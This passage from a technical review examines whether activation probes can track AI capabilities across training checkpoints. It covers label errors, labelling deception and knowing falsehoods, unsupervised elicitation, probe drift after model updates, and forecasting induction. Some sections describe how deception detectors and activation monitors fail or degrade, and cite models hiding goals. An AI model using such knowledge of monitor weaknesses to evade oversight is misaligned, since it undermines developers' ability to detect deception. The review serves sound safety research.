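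The same researchers shuffled the labels 20 times and computed a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but the spread between shuffles grew at later checkpoints. A single shuffle there could score well or badly by luck, so one shuffled run per checkpoint is a weak control late in training.

### What label errors do to a curve

Where people or models supply the labels, some labels are wrong. Suppose a variable has two values, and a fraction e of the test labels are wrong at random, whatever the true value and whatever the probe's answer. A probe with true accuracy a agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its observed accuracy is

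a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a random 15% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.15), a probe whose true accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 will appear to improve from 0.71 to 0.815. The rise shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, and even a perfect probe would score only 0.85. If each checkpoint gets its own test sample, detecting the smaller rise with the same confidence takes about three and a half times as many examples. The problem is manageable because random errors leave the order of the checkpoints intact, and a researcher who knows e can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the observed score and dividing by 1 − 2e.

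Errors that follow a surface cue are much worse. Imagine that annotators mark a machine as compromised whenever its log contains the words "access granted", and that this rule happens to be right 85% of the time. The error rate is again 0.15. Compare a probe that detects only those words with one that reads the machine's true state:

| What the probe detects | True accuracy | Score if label errors are random | Score if label errors follow the cue |
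|---|---|---|---|
| The words "access granted" | 0.85 | 0.745 | 1.00 |
| The machine's true state | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When a cue in the text causes the labelling errors, a probe that detects the cue scores higher than one that tracks the true state. If the model learned to represent the true state and the probe came to rely on it, the curve would fall. Even an untrained network preserves much of the wording of its input, so a probe could probably detect the phrase from the first checkpoint, leaving no room for improvement. Held-out examples don't reveal the problem, because the same annotators labelled them by the same rule. The correction for random errors makes the estimate worse. Applied to the phrase detector's perfect score, it gives an impossible accuracy of 1.21, but with a milder dependence on the cue it would give a wrong number that looks plausible.

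Labels from another language model can contain errors that the usual measure of accuracy misses. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026 preprint) collected 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it takes to be false, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Random errors at that rate would shrink a rise in accuracy by about 1.5%, too little to notice. But language models had filtered the labels, and the estimate comes from comparing them with the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5. If the same phrasing misleads both the filtering models and Claude Fable 5, the 0.74% does not include the resulting errors.

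Model-written examples carry a similar risk. In the workshop paper *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) had a small language model write extra spam messages based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, which suggests that they had begun to fit the language model's style. Some of the generated messages were also very similar to one another.

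Their main result is more hopeful, and it qualifies the earlier point that a handful of successes is of little use. With one to ten positive examples, the best probes did better when the researchers used all their negative examples (1,750 for spam) than when they kept the classes equal. The average gain in AUROC was 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. But these were finished models that represent spam well, so an unfamiliar capability in a half-trained model may need many more examples.

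### Labels for deception and intention

For some variables, it is hard to say what would count as an error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples needed to test a deception detector, because they cannot confidently label transcripts as deceptive or honest. The paper is mainly concerned with strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To label a transcript this way, a researcher must know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, but the transcript contains only what the model wrote.

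Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may mislead its owner without any notion of what the owner believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably also acting on reflex. Telling a reflex from a strategy requires varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, the dog's owner could act sceptical and watch whether the dog tries something else.

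Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and unflinching expression. MASK would score this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction, in which case the character was lying but the model was not trying to deceive the user.

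A prompt can also change a model's beliefs. When the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. By contrast, it almost always dropped roles from MASK when the user asked it to stop role-playing. Labeling "I am Qwen" as a lie assumes that the model still believed it was Gemini after the instruction, and the experiment suggests that it did not.

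An observer who knows what someone wants and sees what they do can often work out what they believe. The observer can usually guess what an animal wants, but what a language model wants and what it believes are both uncertain, and a model that only converses has no actions apart from its statements. Several combinations of belief and aim may then fit a transcript equally well. One variable on the intrusion list, whether the defenders have noticed anything, would be hard to label for the same reason if the log recorded only what the defenders wrote to each other.

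Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by labelling a narrower category, knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent. They count a model as believing something if the text in front of it contains clear evidence for it, if the model gives that answer once the researcher removes a pressure to say otherwise and changes nothing else, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Most of their data uses the first criterion, so those labels can be determined from the transcript alone.

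Their construction also controls for the simplest surface cues. In many transcripts the user follows an answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model replies yes or no. A "yes" is true only after an honest answer, so the word alone doesn't reveal the label. In another test, two models with different hidden goals each deny having a particular goal, which only one of them has. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, yet a probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. No phrase in the text can account for this, but the models have different weights, so something other than the falsehood might distinguish their activations.

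Smith and colleagues had already considered falsehood as a target and expected many of the same problems. It isn't clear whether a line spoken in a role counts as a falsehood, and training a model on a supposed fact doesn't always make the model believe it, especially if the fact is implausible. Labeling only falsehoods also excludes true but misleading statements, which a capable deceiver might prefer.

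Tyagi and Heimersheim use a related precaution, keeping only examples where the model's answers to neutral questions show that it knows the right answer. In a finished model, this separates dishonesty from ignorance. During training, the test set would change from checkpoint to checkpoint, because more examples would pass the filter as the model learned.

### Doing without labels

If labels are this hard to get, a natural idea is to find what a network represents as true without using any. Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The researcher takes a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each of them twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher normalises the activations within each group to remove the trace of the final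 word. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training the probe minimises the sum over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from assigning every statement a probability of one half. The hope was that few features of a network other than its knowledge would be this consistent.

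*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. A low loss therefore can't show that a probe has found knowledge.

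The proof doesn't establish which property a probe will find in practice, so the researchers ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not state her view on the final question. Almost half of the probes then predicted Alice's answers about companies, although all of them had the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers expect this kind of confusion to persist because representing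 what various people believe is useful to a model trained on human writing.

Later work tried to repair the method or replace it. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues grouped similar activations and normalised each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues instead used an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The algorithm did no better than guessing on a task they designed to defeat it, where the preferred poems were the ones that mention the sun.

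In the preprint *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods on less convenient data. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of factual accuracy. The researchers also trained methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, and tested whether they could detect malicious ones. No method trained on those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated easy task, comparing the size of numbers, reached 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

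Data is normally heavily unbalanced before a dangerous capability appears, so the second result counts against using these methods on early checkpoints. Canavan and colleagues also warn that where no ground truth exists, a failure can go unnoticed until it does serious damage. Tracking would probably add another problem. If an unsupervised probe finds whatever feature is most prominent, and a different one becomes prominent halfway through training, the curve will jump even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

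### When the model knows more than its labellers

People turned to these methods partly because a model may represent things that no labeller knows. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts their central distinction between a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

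The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer wherever the labellers are right, so those examples don't determine which one a probe learns. Where the labellers are wrong, only the human simulator matches the label. Human judgement plays the same role here as the cue in the "access granted" example. Suppose a specialist reviewing a network misses a route to a server, but the model represents that route. A probe that reads the model's representation correctly will be marked wrong. As checkpoints overtake the specialists, such cases accumulate, and such a probe's score levels off or declines.

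Wen and colleagues tested their label-free algorithm on guessing the gender of a blog's author, a task where pretrained models are far better than people. When prompted with human labels, the models did not show their full ability, so the labellers' limits carried over. A supervised probe trained on such labels would presumably have the same limits.

The developer can sometimes check a label afterwards by having someone try the disputed route in a copy of the network, then correct the label if the route works. Cases where a probe confidently disagrees with the experts would be worth reviewing. Such checks won't help with questions that can't be tested later, such as what a defender believed at a certain moment. Farquhar and colleagues add that researchers have no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as distinct from what the researchers know or think it knows.

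### Simulators, unfamiliar test sets and interventions

Researchers can keep exact labels by simulating a situation and writing the text from the simulator's records. A simulated office network can produce emails, logs and command histories, with the true state of every machine known at each step. Researchers can also generate as many altered cases as they want, such as ones with revoked passwords. But the templates that turn records into text may introduce new cues, and a real intrusion will look different from a simulated one. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe most of their data as artificial, though their probes carried over to simulated office and coding tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second aim.

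Testing on examples built in a different way gives some protection against those cues. A random split of one dataset doesn't, because both halves share the same templates and annotators. In one comparison, Ravulapalli and Chadha used different wordings for training, choosing settings and the final test. For an intrusion, a second team could build the test set with different software and log formats, and include many cases where the obvious cue suggests the wrong label. The choice of examples can greatly change the scores. In the OLMo study, high early scores disappeared with one set of benign prompts and returned with another.

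Researchers can also rely less on labels by intervening on the activations. In Othello-GPT, changing the represented board changed the predicted moves in the way the rules require. In a domain with less clear rules, a researcher could push the activations towards "the defenders have noticed" and check whether the model's next commands become more cautious. Someone still has to judge what counts as cautious, but visible behaviour is easier to judge than hidden beliefs.

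The evidence from realistic code is mixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed activations towards the value that the probe had decoded and, as a control, towards a wrong value. Pushing towards the wrong value did harm in all 18 runs on synthetic prompts, as expected, but on real executed code it repaired some errors in every model. In the cleanest case the decoded value did better (0.49 against 0.33), but part of the improvement evidently did not depend on the value. Interventions also require behaviour that can change, so at a checkpoint that cannot yet carry out an intrusion, an intervention's effect on the next command may reveal little about whether the probe has found the right variable.

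## Can probe readings from different checkpoints be compared?

Even with a sensible variable and exact labels, a drop in a probe's score from 0.86 at one checkpoint to 0.71 at a later one could have different causes. The model could have lost information about the variable, or it could still represent the variable as well as ever but in a form the probe no longer fits. Training changes the weights of every layer at once, and the training objective doesn't require a piece of information to stay in the same direction of activation space.

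A frozen probe can't separate these explanations, because its score depends both on how well the model represents the variable and on how closely the representation still resembles the one the probe was trained on. A refitted probe follows the representation as it changes, but it needs labelled examples at every checkpoint. If the variable is the state of a simulated computer network, the same labels can be reused, because they describe the inputs, which stay the same. If the variable is whether the model succeeded or lied, someone has to label new examples each time, because the model's behaviour changes. Refitting also hides the change in the representation, and each new fit adds some variation of its own.

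That variation can be large. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a preprint, compares prompts and the probes fitted to them, but the same problem applies to checkpoints. The researchers fitted truth probes on trials involving an ally, under different versions of an instruction, and tested them on trials involving a rival. Under one version, a refitted probe and a frozen one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Between versions that produced nearly the same rate of deception, AUROC differed by a median of 0.335 for the refitted probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe. The researchers warn, though, that a frozen probe isn't automatically the better measurement.

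### Drift and loss in two dimensions

Imagine a layer whose activations consist of just two numbers. The "yes" cases form a round cloud centred on (1, 0) and the "no" cases a round cloud centred on (−1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe fitted here looks only at the first number and answers "yes" if it is positive. It is right 97.7% of the time. Further training can then move the clouds in several ways:

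| Change to the clouds | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% |
| Both rotate by 60° around the origin | 84.1% | 0.921 | 97.7% |
| Both rotate by 90° | 50.0% | 0.500 | 97.7% |
| Each moves halfway towards the origin | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% |
| Both shift to the right by 1 | 75.0% | 0.998 | 97.7% |

The frozen probe gives the same reading when the clouds rotate by 60°, which destroys no information, as when they move closer together, which does destroy some. Only the refitted probe distinguishes the two changes. When both clouds shift to the right, the frozen probe ranks the cases as well as before, but its threshold is in the wrong place, so its accuracy falls while its AUROC stays the same.

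If the direction a probe reads rotates by an angle θ, the frozen probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the clouds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives this rule for equal round clouds and measures the angles in real models. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, rotated the safety direction by 30.5° to 35.1°, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17.1° to 33.6°. At 35.1°, a probe would keep 82% of the separation, and its accuracy in the toy layer would fall only to about 95%. Real clouds are not round, however, and a small rotation towards a direction in which activations vary widely could lower accuracy more than this.

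The researchers also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, the labels split the prompt groups arbitrarily into two halves. In three model families the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 of those controls, and in another family slightly less. The rotation therefore seems to affect the activation space quite generally, and a developer should expect it for world-model variables too.

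### How much movement to expect

Whether probe readings can be compared depends largely on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions between successive stages of two Olmo models. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters (about 44°) and 0.83 at 32 billion (about 34°). Among the models from the later stages, it was at least 0.998 (less than 4°). A series of readings running from pretraining into fine-tuning would have a break at the boundary, even if it were smooth on either side.

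In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. By contrast, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) found that probes from the original Llama-3.3-70B kept their accuracy on fine-tuned versions of the model, but cautioned that their calibration may shift.

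Ravulapalli and Chadha provide the most direct measurement for reinforcement learning. They followed OLMo-3-7B through public checkpoints of a run that rewarded it for correct code, and probed for facts declared in the prompt. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell to 0.792.

Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly decline to divide the frozen probe's loss of 0.150 into 0.072 of lost information and 0.078 of drift. A refitted linear probe can also lose accuracy because the information has taken a less linear form, or because there are no longer enough examples to find it. In another analysis of the same run, their refitted probe showed no detectable trend, so it is unclear whether the model lost any information. The choice of method still matters, because the frozen probe showed a decline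 about twice as large as the refitted probe did for the same model and task.

### Updates to finished models

The broadest test of frozen probes is in a preprint by Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on two finished models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied the same probes to updated versions of those models. The probes had four targets: harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. There were 2,520 test cells, one for each combination of model, target, update, layer and random training sample.

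Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The rest used adapters (LoRA), small trained matrices that modify the original weights. QLoRA trains an adapter on an already quantized model. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
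|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

How much a probe degraded depended nearly as much on what it detected as on the update. Probes for personal information suffered a large drop in 57.1% of cells, compared with only 7.9% for probes that separated safe from unsafe prompts. One probe that still works is therefore poor evidence that the others in a set do. AUROC also understates the practical damage. For harmful prompts, it fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.10.

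Most of this loss came from drift: when Duan refitted probes in 42 of the cells, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. He also found a repair that needs no labels. He runs the same unlabelled text through the original and updated models and finds a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones as closely as possible. He then applies the frozen probe to Ah′ instead of h′, where h′ is an activation vector from the updated model.

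In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was fairly lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes worse, as expected if the real maps were recovering a correspondence. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar repair in all nine of its cases.

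These results are encouraging for maintaining a probe on a deployed model, but Duan's updates were small changes to finished models. Most of a model's representations form during pretraining, and no result here shows that realignment would work across a large part of pretraining.

Realignment also has a more basic limitation for early warning. If a checkpoint doesn't yet represent a variable, a probe trained on it and then frozen has learned little except noise. A map from later activations back to that checkpoint would tend to discard the new variable, because the map is fitted to reproduce activations that lack it. Frozen probes and realignment therefore suit information the model already represents, and the developer has to refit the probe to detect a variable as it forms.

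### Good ranking, wrong level

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, a preprint by Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), appears to show that frozen probes can keep working through long stretches of pretraining. They tried to predict benchmark results from a model's activations, without having it write out any answers. The label for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct, usually out of eight during pretraining. The probe predicted this share from the activations for the question alone.

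Their best design, the submodel probe, is a small transformer. Each of its layers receives the output of the layer before it and compressed activations from the matching layer of the main model, so the probe can use how the activations change with depth. At step 800,000 of OLMo-3-7B, it reached an average AUROC of 0.79 over six benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. Simple linear probes reached 0.58, no better than a line fitted to the model's prediction error on each question.

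The submodel probes also transferred to later checkpoints. One trained at step 200,000 scored 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final pretraining checkpoint. On Apertus-8B, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 on a checkpoint more than two million steps later. Liu and colleagues infer that the relation between hidden states and success is an invariant property of the architecture.

Some questions are hard at every checkpoint, and the probes may transfer well merely because they learned to recognise those questions. Liu and colleagues compared their probes with linear probes and with the fit to prediction error, but a classifier trained only on the text of the questions would have tested this possibility more directly.

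Their own damage test gives some reason to take it seriously. They added random noise to every weight of the OLMo checkpoint from step 800,000. At the higher noise level, the model's true average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, while the average predicted by the probe fell from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third as much. The probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.760.

Suppose, for example, that a probe predicts success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on four questions, an average of 0.55. The original model solves the first two, so its true average is 0.5. After damage, it solves only the first, and its average falls to 0.25. If the predictions don't change, the AUROC is a perfect 1.0 both times, because every solved question still ranks above every unsolved one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores within a checkpoint, so it doesn't measure whether the scores as a whole have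 moved by the right amount from one checkpoint to the next.

The same thing happened on Apertus without deliberate damage. When the researchers applied the probe from step 400,000 to later checkpoints, its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138, while its AUROC stayed near 0.74 on most of them. A developer could still use this probe to tell which questions the model would probably get right, but could be badly misled about how capable the model had become. High AUROCs at every checkpoint would not reveal the problem.

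### When the score stops moving

Even a refitted probe with a well-placed threshold can stop being informative once its accuracy reaches its maximum. In the preprint *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps during its first 36,000 steps of training. The probes had to tell apart pairs of sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Their mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps.

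He therefore proposed measuring how much noise a probe can tolerate. After fitting a probe f to the activations h of layer ℓ, he added random noise to the test activations, in increasing amounts, until accuracy fell below 60%. The critical noise of the layer is

σ*(ℓ) = min { σ : accuracy of f on h + ε < 0.6 }, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The values of σ come from a fixed list from 0.1 to 100. A low critical noise means the representation is fragile. Two probes with the same accuracy can have different critical noise, for instance because the classes lie farther apart in one case, or because the model encodes the information in more directions.

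Reblitz-Richardson also built a harder test whose sentences contain no strongly loaded words, so that the moral difference depends on context. For example, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. He compared the two moral tests with tests of sentiment and syntax:

| Test | Accuracy from word counts alone | First step with mean accuracy of 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
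|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning from context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Correct or incorrect syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

The probes rise in order of how easily word counts alone can solve each test, so the dates of these rises partly reflect surface cues. Probes trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shares almost no contrasting words with them give better evidence for the contextual representation. In the finished model, these probes scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a classifier based on word counts.

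Judged by critical noise, both representations seemed to grow more brittle after their accuracy had levelled off. For the loaded words, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. For the contextual test, it peaked at 5.1 around step 5,000 and ended at 2.5.

Reblitz-Richardson then found that activation scale caused most of this. If training halves the size of every activation, noise half as strong will confuse the probe just as much, even though the classes are no harder to separate. In OLMo-2 1B, activations grow about eightfold from the early to the late layers, which makes the late layers look more robust than they are. When he rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size and refitted the probes, the declines for loaded words and for the contextual test both disappeared. The values for loaded words were 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000.

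He recommends the rescaled measure for comparing layers and considers the raw one valid within a layer, including across checkpoints. The claim about checkpoints seems inconsistent with his own data. The raw values fell in early, middle and late layers, and rescaling removed the overall fall, so the size of the activations in a given layer apparently changes during training. Comparisons over time should therefore use the rescaled measure too.

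Some evidence suggests that the corrected measure can detect differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early checkpoint on moral stories, repeated moral statements or unrelated text, and probe accuracy was 0.74 to 0.75 for all of them. Rescaled critical noise was 1.37 for repeated statements, 1.75 for moral stories and 1.87 for unrelated text. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between repeated statements and moral stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

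A simpler response to saturation is to use a harder test. Scores on the contextual test still had room to rise at step 36,000, though their plateau at 0.77 might reflect the limits of the probe, which averages activations over the whole sentence, as much as those of the model.

### Controls for a comparable series

The developer should fix the test inputs, the layer and the token position before the run starts. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap between the final layer's probe accuracy and the best layer's grew steadily, reaching 0.317 by the end of training. Choosing the best layer anew at each checkpoint would mix changes in the model with changes in the layer being probed. It would also inflate the scores if the choice relied on the test data, which is why Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older sweeps. Scores from different pipelines shouldn't be plotted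 on the same graph, because even seemingly minor differences in implementation can affect them. On Pythia-1.4B, their main implementation ended at around 0.7, while a second one with its own choice of layer reached 0.972.

How much a probe's readings drift may depend on which token position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed for the authorship of a text before and after post-training. Probes that read the tokens of the text itself changed little, but post-training reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even probes trained and tested on the same version of the model did worse at that position after post-training, on at least one set of texts. Duan's probes and those of Ravulapalli and Chadha all read the end of the prompt, which may be one reason they worked less well on later checkpoints. Reading earlier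 tokens as well would help, at least for variables the model has already computed by that point.

It makes sense to run both a frozen probe and a refitted one at each checkpoint, using the same number of training examples throughout. If only the frozen probe declines, drift is the likely cause, and realignment can test this. Each refit also needs several random splits of the data. In Reblitz-Richardson's contextual test, accuracy first reached 0.70 at step 4,000 with two of the four splits and at step 7,000 with the other two, so a 1,000-step difference between two variables could easily be chance.

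If a probe triggers an alarm at a fixed score, developers also need to check that threshold. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reset a frozen probe's threshold after fine-tuning, using only benign prompts. This raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713 in one test. In another comparison, on Llama, it helped in eight of twelve combinations of layer and random seed but made results worse in the other four. Resetting the threshold also hides any real change in the scores of benign prompts, so developers would need to keep the raw scores too.

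The developer should check the checkpoints themselves, since Ravulapalli and Chadha had to drop one Pythia model because its published collection contained duplicate weights. It would also be worth repeating Liu and colleagues' damage test during the run by adding known amounts of noise to a copy of a checkpoint, measuring how far its performance falls on the relevant task, and seeing whether the probe's reading falls in proportion. A probe that responds weakly to damage could still detect improvement, but the developer would have little basis for estimating the gain in ability from a rise in the probe's score.

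## When does a rising probe score count as a warning?

Suppose a probe's score climbs from 0.60 to 0.75 over ten checkpoints, and the readings are comparable. The model may be about to gain the capability the probe is meant to anticipate, but it may also have it already or never gain it. The rise is a warning only if similar rises in other runs came well before the capability and rarely occurred in runs where it never appeared.

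Researchers seldom check all of this. The most thorough attempt so far is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint whose experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

### How to score a forecast

Howe scores early warnings like weather forecasts, by checking them against what later happens. The event to be predicted is the first time the model's behaviour crosses a fixed standard. A forecasting rule uses only the readings up to the present and may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the event has no lead time, and an event without an alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the capability that still trigger an alarm.

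Howe first set the event criterion at half of the run's highest score, which nobody can know until the run is over. In one Pythia run, a single outlier late in training shifted the criterion enough to make it useless, and Howe switched to absolute standards.

An alarm rule must also account for noise. If a probe's score independently has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by luck at each of 100 checkpoints, the rule will raise a false alarm in 63% of runs. *Learning to Read Out* uses a stricter rule to date when categories of words become decodable in Pythia. Balanced accuracy must reach at least 0.55 and exceed its starting value by at least 0.05, then stay at that level for the next two checkpoints. In the example above, requiring three crossings in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. The real improvement would be smaller because successive readings of one model are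 not independent, and waiting for confirmation delays the alarm by two checkpoints. The checkpoints must therefore be much closer together than the amount of advance warning the developer hopes to get.

A probe can detect a problem reliably without detecting it early. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied probes that watch for a model getting stuck in a loop while it writes. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of these failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. These delays occurred within single pieces of text, not over a training run, but a probe with a high AUROC across checkpoints could also raise its first alarm only after a problem had begun.

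### Forecasting induction in small transformers

Howe's main experiment concerns induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned "Marlow Street" and the word "Marlow" appears again, a model capable of induction will predict "Street". Transformers do this with attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens each position takes information from. A previous-token head in an early layer gives each position information about the token just before it. An induction head in a later layer can then find the token that followed "Marlow" earlier and copy it.

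Induction needs previous-token heads, so their formation might be an early sign of it. To test this, Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which the current token determines how likely each next token is, and passages recur at varying distances. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 were capability-blocked runs. Ten trained on a version of the language without repeated passages, so copying was never rewarded, and five had a single layer, which is too few for this mechanism.

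Howe counted induction as present when the model's advantage on repeated tokens reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A gain of 2 nats multiplies a token's probability by about 7.4. In the 30 unblocked runs, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. The runs raised alarms in nearly the same order as they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training up to that point. None of the blocked runs raised an alarm.

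A rule based on training loss also reached a rank correlation of 0.977, after Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, because the loss falls as induction arrives. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone and concluded that this was a mistake. The small improvements in copying before the jump did not predict when it would happen (rank correlation −0.03). This is some evidence that internal measurements can add information beyond a finer behavioural score.

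The timing of induction was already roughly known for this recipe, since anyone who had seen these 30 runs would expect it somewhere in a window of 1,750 steps. Using the alarm, Howe narrowed that window to 300 steps, a factor of about six. Howe set the narrower window by split-conformal prediction, measuring how far induction fell from the predicted date in 15 of the runs and using the spread of these errors to set an interval meant to contain 90% of future events. The interval contained the event in all of the other 15 runs.

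Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on new settings. It predicted 10 of 10 events in a wider model with less repetition, and 9 of 10 in a new language of the same type. It also raised no false alarms in the three blocked runs that accompanied each test. But halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a fixed lead of 975 steps would have been badly wrong. The ratio was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, which gives

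t_event ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm

Howe noticed this only after the fact, then tested whether induction would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step in five new runs at another learning rate. It did in all five. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Howe's only explanation for the ratio is a hypothesis that different things the model could learn compete for its weight updates.

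These results are impressive for such a small project, but the previous-token score is not a world-model probe. It measures where a head attends, so it needs no labels. Howe knew what to measure because earlier researchers had worked out how induction operates in finished models.

### A language built to cause false alarms

The blocked runs in the first language were an easy test to pass because, without repeated passages, previous-token heads weren't useful and didn't form. Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so previous-token heads are useful whether or not anything repeats.

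| Alarm rule | Language | Rank correlation | Median lead (steps) | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score | Simple | 0.977 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
| Previous-token score | Trap | not reported | not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token score and early copying together | Trap | 1.000 | 1,900 | 0 of 10 |
| Early rise in the induction score | Trap | 0.988 | 550 | 0 of 10 |

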